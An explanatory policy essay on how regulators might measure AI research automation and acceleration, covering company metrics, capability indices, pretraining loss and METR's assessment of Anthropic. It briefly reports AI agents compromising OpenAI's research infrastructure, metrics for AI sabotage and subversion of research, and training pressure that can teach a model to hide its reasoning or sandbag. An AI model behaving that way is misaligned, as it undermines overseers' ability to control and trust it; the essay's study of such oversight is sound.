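A developer's accounts, payroll and computing logs already contain evidence of how much of its research is done by AI, and collecting this evidence doesn't require anyone to work without AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics in four groups, and rates how easily a company could collect each one and how commercially sensitive it would be.

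| Group | Metric | Ease of collection | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI scores on research tasks | High | Low |
| Experiments | AI alone compared with people and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Share of staged AI sabotage that the company catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
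| Experiments | Yearly fall in computing power needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| Surveys | AI use in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Operations | Defects in AI-produced work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
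| Operations | Real attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisation | Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Organisation | Split of computing power between uses | Moderate to high | High |
| Organisation | Capital share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Organisation | Actions AI may take without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

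Four of these metrics (staged sabotage, misaligned behaviour, defects and subversion) concern how well people oversee AI research, not how much of it AI does, so they might be more useful for deciding when a duty should end than when it should begin.

The organisational metrics are fairly easy to collect, but disclosing them could help competitors. METR reports that Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions in October. Chan and Padarath's team suggest that governments collect several of the metrics confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would help a government follow the trend, but they couldn't trigger a duty for one company.

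### Capital share and computing power

The capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes on computing power:

capital share = computing costs of research / (computing costs + staff costs + other costs of research) × 100

If AI systems take over work from people, a company should spend more on computing power relative to salaries, so its capital share should rise. Companies already separate these costs for budgeting and tax. But the capital share also rises if a company trains bigger models, if chips become more expensive, or if staff waste computing power.

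Suppose two companies start with identical accounts. In the second year, Company A buys $1 billion of chips for a larger training run and changes nothing else. Company B hands much of its experimental work to AI agents, spends $140 million more on running them, and gives its researchers a raise.

| $ million | Both, first year | Company A, second year | Company B, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training and experiments | 630 | 1,630 | 630 |
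| Computing power for research agents | 70 | 70 | 210 |
| Staff | 250 | 250 | 300 |
| Other | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Capital share | 70% | 85% | 70% |
| Agents' share of computing costs | 10% | 4% | 25% |

Company A's capital share rises from 70% to 85%, although AI does no more of its research than before. Company B has automated a lot of work, but its capital share hasn't changed. A law with an 80% threshold would apply to the wrong company. The result also depends on accounting rules. If Company A spread the cost of its chips over five years, its computing costs would be $900 million out of $1.2 billion, or 75%, which is below the threshold.

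The split of computing power distinguishes the two companies much better. For this metric, a company would report how many operations it uses for each stage of training, for experiments, for testing, for its own use of AI and for serving customers. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal use with customer use. Both tend to grow as a company grows, so a rise in internal use relative to customer use is better evidence of automation than a rise in internal use alone.

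This ratio would also rise if a company lost customers. It could fall if the company's models became more efficient, even if they did the same research. A safety measure can also change the ratio. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company temporarily shut down a training system on 20 July 2026 after agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, fell sharply. Agents' share of the total would rise at such a time even if they did no extra work. Averaging over a quarter would reduce this problem.

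A statute would also have to define internal use. During reinforcement learning, a model generates large amounts of text as part of its training. One company might count this text as training and another as internal use, which could make their figures impossible to compare.

### Headcount and researchers' time

Automation may let a company do the same research with fewer people, so a fall in the number of researchers may be evidence of automation. Payroll records show this number, though the law would have to exclude staff who build products or work in sales. Funding, the job market or a change of strategy could also cause such a fall.

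The number of researchers at a company could rise until automation is almost complete. If AI systems do everything except choose the direction of research, people who can choose well become more valuable, and the company may hire more of them. A trigger based on falling headcount could therefore take effect only after most of the research had been automated.

The mix of staff may change earlier. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior technical staff have made up a smaller share of the company's hires. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that the share fell from 27% to 9%. Hiring managers at Anthropic now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, which fits with automation of routine work. But the share would also fall if the company simply wanted more experienced people.

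Records of how researchers spend their time would give more direct evidence. Software could sort what appears on their screens into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, directing AI systems and reviewing the systems' output. If researchers moved from doing the work themselves to directing and reviewing AI systems' work, this would be strong evidence of automation.

However, a change in the company's priorities could also shift how researchers spend their time, and the software can't record the time someone spends thinking about a problem on the way home. Review time is particularly hard to interpret. It might fall because AI systems make fewer mistakes, or because people have stopped checking. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Monitoring staff this closely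 also raises privacy concerns, which a company would have to settle before it could report anything.

### Decisions and permissions

People still supply most of the judgement in AI research, so the use of AI in major decisions would be especially important evidence of automation. Chan and colleagues propose a short survey each time a company makes a decision such as launching a large training run, dividing computing power between teams or deploying a model. Staff would record whether AI systems proposed the options, analysed the data or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. They would also record how people oversaw these systems.

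A rise in the number of AI recommendations a company adopted would suggest that AI had begun to direct research as well as carry it out. But the company might also have faced easier decisions that quarter, or staff might have become more willing to admit using AI. Staff may understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and they may disagree about how much a recommendation mattered. A company could add questions about AI's recommendations to the form that managers already sign before a training run, which would at least give an assessor a dated record.

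A permission list sets out what a company's AI systems may do and what human approval they need. It could cover changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models and opening sensitive data. If the list of actions that need no approval grows, the company is probably automating more. But the list may also grow because the company added permissions that its AI systems rarely use, or divided one broad permission into several narrow ones.

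Permission lists have two advantages for a legal test. First, the test can be a yes-or-no question, such as whether any AI system may start a training run above a certain size without a person's approval. Second, a company has to grant a permission before its AI systems can properly use it, whereas most of the other records show automation that has already happened. The main weakness is that written rules may not match practice. If a manager approves 200 training runs a day without reading the requests, the list still shows that every run requires human approval.

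### The figures companies have published

*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that evidence on research automation depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic and OpenAI have since published much more, but they count different things.

The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. The word "leads" is from Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. People supervise the work Claude leads only at a high level, so the figure should exclude work in which Claude writes the code but a researcher directs each step.

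A statute that used such a share would have to specify the unit. Suppose AI leads 26 of a company's 100 tasks, each of those 26 would take a person one hour, and each of the other 74 would take ten hours. AI then leads 26% of the tasks but about 3% of the work measured in hours.

AI's share of a company's work can also rise without AI replacing any human work. In data from August 2025, Anthropic found that 27% of the work its staff did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. If a company's staff still did 100 days of work and AI added 35 days' worth of projects that nobody would otherwise have attempted, AI would account for 26% of the total.

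Anthropic's figure for code is much higher. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its production codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's leadership estimates the share at above 90% if scripts and experimental code are included. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrects a widely shared post that misread the 80% as a share of engineers.

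A law with a 50% threshold would apply to Anthropic if it measured the share of code that AI writes, but not if it measured the share of work that AI leads. The second measure is closer to what a trigger should detect, because AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much.

On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". By this it meant a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research while people direct it, some of them a few days' work for a skilled person. This definition describes an ability, so it doesn't show how much of OpenAI's research the system does. On that question, the company reported that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked.

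OpenAI also reported that the median researcher used more than $600 of AI output a day, at the prices it charges customers. It counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including project managers and support staff. A price cut would lower the $600 figure even if researchers used the same amount of AI. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly.

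Anthropic reported a ratio of 6 to 1 for August, twice OpenAI's, but the two ratios can't be used to compare how much research each company had automated. Anthropic compared the hours of interactive agents with those of its employees, including people outside research, while OpenAI counted only its research organisation. The ratio also depends on whether an agent's hours include waiting. According to Dominguez, agents at Anthropic spend 80% of an interactive session waiting for a person to answer, so six hours of such sessions would contain only 1.2 hours of activity.

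Agent time is also a poor measure of completed work. At OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

### A standard list of research tasks

Epoch AI has proposed a common list of the tasks involved in AI research, modelled on O*NET, a database that economists use to study about 1,000 jobs in the US economy. O*NET itself is too general for this purpose. One of its tasks for computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything they do.

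Epoch AI's list has six categories: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and experiments, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. Their subcategories contain more than 60 tasks in total. For example, one subcategory of running training and tests is monitoring training runs, which means watching for problems and restoring a run when something goes wrong. Epoch AI divided a task further if AI might automate its parts at very different times. It then rated how far current AI systems automate each task, from 0 to 5.

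OpenAI has already used the six categories to sort the tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from its researchers' use of coding agents. Every category grew between January and August 2026, and technical help and monitoring runs grew notably. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of what the agents wrote. If Anthropic published the same breakdown, outsiders could see whether both companies had automated the same kinds of work. They can't tell this from the figures of 26% at one company and 3.1 agent-workdays at the other.

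Even with a shared list, the figures wouldn't be fully comparable unless companies also measured each task in the same way. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. Tokens are easier to count, but counting them gives too little weight to decisions. An agent might need a few sentences to choose an experiment and thousands of lines of code to run it, so planning could remain a small fraction of tokens even if AI made every important choice.

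Even the share of tasks automated could mislead a regulator. Suppose AI does 59 of 60 tasks and people only choose which projects to pursue. The company's progress may still depend on how fast those people can choose. When AI takes over that last task, the reported share rises by less than two percentage points, but research could speed up greatly. A law could name the tasks that matter most, such as deciding whether to scale up a new training method, and require companies to report on each one separately.

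Someone would also have to keep the list up to date. Epoch AI points out that AI systems may not need to do everything researchers do now, such as writing memos for colleagues, and may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. If the law kept today's list, a company could automate all its research while some listed tasks still appeared not to be automated.

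## Measuring the pace of AI progress itself

Company records can show that AI systems do more of a developer's research, but not whether its models are improving faster. A law could use a direct measure of improvement, such as the slope of a capability index, the fall in pretraining loss, or the computing power the developer needs to reach a fixed score. These indicators reflect everything that slows research down, including bad ideas and long training runs, so a regulator wouldn't have to estimate how much uplift speeds up progress.

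### How a capability index works

Because a capability index draws on many benchmarks, it can keep rising after the best models have saturated the easier ones. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, which combined 37 benchmarks in spring 2026, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* It borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has an ability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D*, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is

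score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* reflects how sharply scores rise with ability. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results at once. Models that took both an old benchmark and a new one tie the two together.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and *a* is 0.1. A model with an ability of 140 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 73%, one at 170 should score 95%, and one at 180 should score 98%. The last ten points of ability add only three percentage points to the score, so a few badly graded questions could change a strong model's estimated ability a lot. A benchmark with a difficulty of 170 would separate the two strongest models much better, because they should score 50% and 73% on it.

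The points on such a scale have no natural size. If an analyst assumes that hard tasks are spread over a wider range of difficulty, a model that starts to solve them gains more points, and steady progress can look like acceleration.

The measured pace also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI, which probably contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch AI's. On the AECI, Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. Outsiders who converted its score to Epoch AI's scale placed it roughly on the existing trend.

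### Choosing the baseline

Acceleration is the slope of the index in one period divided by its slope in an earlier period, so measuring it requires choosing where the earlier period ends. After testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried two break points. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86x. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28x. The 67.4-point slope is based on very few models, all released within about two months.

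The choice of companies matters just as much. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best ECI score in the industry began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. OpenAI's models account for that change. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but had a similar acceleration in late 2025. If a statute compared every company with the industry's pace in 2023, OpenAI might have reached 2x in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. If it compared each company with its own pace in 2025, Anthropic would be near 2x today and OpenAI might not be.

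### Pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Its perplexity, e^*L*, would be 4, meaning that it was as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower loss.

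In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own code. METR analysed these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The calculation excludes OpenAI's newest internal model. The size of the change is surprising because steady growth in computing power normally brings smaller and smaller reductions in loss.

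But 7.1x is a poor estimate of how much OpenAI's research has sped up, because the baseline was unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the delayed research and spare computing power within a few months. That would make loss fall steeply without any help from AI. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but argues that METR should have ruled it out first. A backlog would eventually run out, so the next few models should help settle the question.

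Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A trigger based on loss would have missed that gain.

The two indicators now disagree about OpenAI in the other direction. Its models' loss broke sharply from the earlier trend in 2026, but the ECI and another index, the MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. Until someone explains the disagreement, the choice of indicator could determine whether a law applies to OpenAI.

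Prediction losses are also hard to compare across companies, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character passage, each with a total loss of 400. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.6 and 2.0. A statute could avoid this problem by using loss per character, which is 0.4 for both. It would also need to require the same secret test text for every company, since a model may predict its own developer's code unusually well. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample was small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of its curve is an artefact of the measurement.

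Still, a company can measure loss as soon as pretraining ends, which is a big advantage for a legal test. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and stay within each limit until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), although he sees several drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Such a limit concerns the level of loss rather than its slope, so one measurement of one model would be enough to apply it, but that measurement would not show whether research had sped up.

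### Computing power for a fixed score

The third indicator is how much less computing power a company needs each year to train a model that reaches a given score. If a score of 140 took 9 × 10^24 operations in the first year and 3 × 10^24 in the second, the company's methods became three times as efficient. If in the third year the same score takes only a ninth of the second year's operations, efficiency improved nine-fold in one year, which would have taken two years at the earlier rate.

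This comparison removes the effect of buying more chips. It also uses a single point on the index, so the spacing of the points doesn't matter. However, a company would have to keep training models that are no better than its old ones. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also considers it possible that much algorithmic progress depends on methods that work only at larger scales. If so, the comparison would miss some of the most important advances.

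### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed public attempt to measure one company's acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also showed them measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

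Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR instead relied on Anthropic's scores for them and on the dates when most employees could first use them. Those dates let METR place released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. The estimates based on benchmarks vary considerably:

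| Analysis | Acceleration since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other assumptions, mainly about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the shape of the difficulty scale. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so an assessor could defend 1.1x or 2.9x from the same benchmark results. METR's judgement of about 2x also rests on other evidence, much of which Anthropic redacted.

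METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's index may have understated its models' progress before October 2025, which would make the later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the lower figure understates Anthropic's acceleration. Benchmark scores alone can't show which explanation is right, and a law with a threshold of 1.5x would apply to Anthropic under the higher figure but not the lower one.

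Including unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. The public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the old pace. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the internal models contradict this explanation, and adding recent ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to about 1.9x. But a smaller acceleration is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data quite well.

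### Whether AI caused it

If the statute requires AI to have caused the acceleration, a court would have to decide both whether progress sped up and whether AI was the cause. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

METR based part of its reasoning on interviews, in which one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This is close to the 10x speedup that Cotra thinks would be needed to double overall progress, but METR considers the polls very loose evidence. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training,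 though staff saw early signs of this. Much of the rest of METR's reasoning is redacted, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

A legal test that uses the 80% figure needs careful wording. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2x, and AI raised it from 1.2x to 2x, a factor of about 1.7. The company would meet the test "progress has doubled, mainly because of AI" but not the test "AI has doubled the pace of progress".

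A cause other than AI research automation can explain an acceleration only if it has grown faster than before. If a company quadruples its computing power every year, that growth already contributes to the earlier rate of progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and a court could check this against records of chips and training runs.

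Computing power for experiments is harder to exclude. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, a company has good reason to give them about *K* times as much computing power, since they can test more ideas. Progress then speeds up by a factor of *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*, with labour contributing 55% of the effect and computing power 45%. Applying this split to METR's figure attributes 44% of the acceleration directly to AI, 36% to computing power and 20% to other causes.

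This split assumes that each extra unit of computing power costs the same. If the cost rises quickly, the company will buy less, and AI's share will be larger. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) reports Tadepalli's calculation that AI's share reaches 80% only if the marginal cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of computing power.

The disagreement may matter less to a court than it seems. Courts often ask whether something would have happened without the alleged cause. In Tadepalli's model, the company buys the additional computing power because AI has made its researchers faster. Without AI, it would have had neither the faster researchers nor the extra experiments, so a court could attribute all 80% to AI. If a statute instead referred to AI's "direct contribution," the figure would be 44%, less than half.

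More staff could also speed up research, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor at Anthropic. In the same model, doubling the research staff and changing nothing else would multiply the pace by 2^0.55, or about 1.5. Payroll records would show whether the company had grown faster than before, but they would be weaker evidence of whether its new researchers were unusually good.

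New training methods are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. As nostalgebraist argues, Anthropic's acceleration could be the same gain that OpenAI got from large-scale reinforcement learning in 2024, arriving a year later. Davidson also thinks part of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning, although he accepts that AI has made research labour much more productive. METR judges that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

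Pretraining loss could help here because reinforcement learning doesn't affect it. If a company's capability index and its pretraining loss began to improve faster at the same time, better reinforcement learning could not be the whole explanation. If only the index improved faster, better reinforcement learning would remain a plausible explanation, but a court might still have to ask whether AI agents had helped develop the new methods.

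A company can also raise its index by training its models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. Constant tuning would raise scores at a constant rate, so tuning could look like acceleration only if the company did more of it over time. Tests on new, secret tasks could reveal the tuning if models improved much less on them than on the familiar tasks. Without such a test, METR's estimate is better evidence about well-specified tasks than about research in general.

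### How long it takes to confirm a doubling

Even if everyone agreed on the index and the baseline, a regulator would need time to tell a faster trend from random variation. Suppose an index has been rising by 14 points a year, long enough for the regulator to know that slope exactly. The pace then doubles to 28 points a year. The company completes one model a month, and each model's score scatters around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. The regulator fits a line to the models completed since the change. The standard error of its slope is

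3 / √Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²

where *t*ᵢ is the date of each model in years and *t̄* is the average date. For six monthly models this gives 8.6 points a year. The true slope is 14 points a year above the old one, or only 1.6 standard errors. The table continues the calculation, and adds the chance that the measured slope will exceed the old one by at least two standard errors, a common standard of proof in statistics.

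| Monthly models | Standard error, points a year | Difference in standard errors | Chance of confirming the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 35% |
| 7 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 52% |
| 9 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 84% |
| 12 | 3.0 | 4.7 | Over 99% |

With nine models the regulator would probably notice the change, but by then eight months would have passed since the first, and the company would have made as much progress as it used to make in sixteen months. These figures are only for detecting that the pace has changed at all. Showing that it has at least doubled takes longer, because if the pace has exactly doubled, the measured pace will fall below 2x about half the time.

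Testing more models would help less than waiting. With four models completed three months apart, the slopes would differ by 2.6 standard errors, almost as many as with nine models completed monthly over nearly the same period. A regulator who tested every internal version of a model would gain some precision but would still have to wait for the two trends to diverge.

The regulator could get an answer sooner by assuming that the new trend starts exactly where the old one ended. Six monthly models would then separate the slopes by 3.7 standard errors. But under this assumption, a single jump in scores can be mistaken for acceleration. If one advance raised every later model's score by 6 points and the slope stayed at 14 points a year, the same calculation after six months would give a slope of about 31 points a year, more than double the old pace, which could trigger a legal duty for the company.

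Anthropic's case has taken even longer than the example. METR dates the change to about October 2025 and published its estimate thirteen months later, and the interval still ran from 1.5x to 2.8x. A law that required 95% confidence in a doubling would not yet have applied to the company.

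## Checking what developers report

Almost every figure behind METR's estimate came from Anthropic, and a regulator would depend on developers in the same way. An inspector can check reported computing power against chips and electricity bills, but research automation leaves no such trace outside the company. A data centre uses the same power whether a person or an AI agent chose its experiments.

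Outsiders also can't try the models that matter most. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that until recently, external evaluators often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. By then the developer may have used the model in-house for a long time. A model that never leaves the company also misses the check that public use provides. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

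That leaves the company's internal records. The most informative ones show how the company improves its models, and competitors could use them to improve their own. A developer therefore has a legitimate commercial reason to withhold the evidence a regulator needs most, and a developer that wanted to hide that it had crossed a threshold could give the same reason.

### Public documents

A careful reader of public documents can notice when a company changes its wording or loses confidence in its tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident because models had saturated its best tests. A regulator could learn from this that the evidence had weakened, but not how close the company was to its threshold.

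Public documents also can't contain what the company doesn't know. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that it had failed to notice for eleven months, and no outside reader could have found the gap during that time.

Many public claims are too vague to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. The same is true of many statements about research automation. No record could disprove a company's claim that AI makes its research "significantly faster", but an assessor can recalculate the figure if the company says that its capability index rose by 27 points in the past year. A law would have to make companies state claims specific enough to check before it paid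 anyone to check them.

### Reviewing a company's own report

At the next level, the company writes the report and an outsider reviews it, usually with access to an unredacted copy. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes one such review. After Anthropic shared its draft on 20 August 2025, METR sent back an "assurance checklist" of assumptions for the company to confirm. For example, Anthropic had to say whether it had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce its measured research abilities, and whether the model had any surprising innovations that METR didn't know about.

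METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers, and METR could also contact other staff. METR had completed only one interview when it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

The review corrected a mistake. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. But METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had grown between models. Those estimates would be central to any measure of acceleration.

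A review of this kind is good at finding weak arguments and honest errors but poor at finding lies, because the company supplies most of the facts. METR acknowledged at the time that it had to assume good faith on many claims, and that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". For instance, a developer could leave its strongest research model out of the report, and the reviewer would find out only if an employee mentioned the model.

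A voluntary review may also never happen. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not done so. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, as part of its assessment of the company's acceleration.

### The factor of two

METR's review of that section best shows what access to a private version can add. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this as Anthropic's belief that research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

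Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

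The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the error in any existing measure of acceleration. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, so it was hardly false. But anyone who read only that statement would have thought the company was more certain than it was about the question that determined whether it had crossed its threshold.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what METR calls the company's "early warning threshold". These judgments are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

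A statute could prevent this problem fairly easily by requiring companies to publish a central estimate and a range instead of a yes or no, and by forbidding them to express more confidence in the public version than in the private one. Someone would still have to compare the two versions, as METR did.

### What METR could not publish

Access to raw data and staff lets an assessor do its own analysis instead of only criticising the company's. For its separate assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, METR received more access than it had expected, according to Brinsa, although Anthropic could decline any individual request.

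The public saw much less. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence behind those conclusions. The company said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

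According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but the analysis behind that finding is one of the parts Anthropic redacted. Outsiders therefore can't assess METR's answer to what may be the most important question for anyone deciding how strict a trigger's duties should be.

Readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Six weeks earlier, Cotra had argued in her own name that outside scientists should be able to reach their own view from the published evidence, trusting evaluators only not to lie. She also pointed out that this is how outsiders can tell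 a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. The assessment of Anthropic's acceleration fell well short of that standard.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said that other labs could use the details to speed up their research. This is a good reason to withhold them, because publishing evidence so that others can check a trigger could cause the acceleration that the trigger is meant to detect.

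Redactions matter less on other subjects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where METR noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Evidence about whether agents misbehave is probably less useful to a competitor than evidence about what makes research faster. A law that relied on public scrutiny could therefore work fairly well for safety practices but badly for research acceleration.

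### Embedded evaluators and their terms

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months and can learn things nobody thought to write down. It might hear about a new model on the day staff start using it, or see that managers approve training runs without reading the requests.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk assessment teams. It encouraged employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) also quotes the terms for publication. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether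 it thinks a redaction was justified.

These categories are narrower than Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR's assessment relied on measurements from training, so how much the narrower categories matter will depend on whether they include such measurements.

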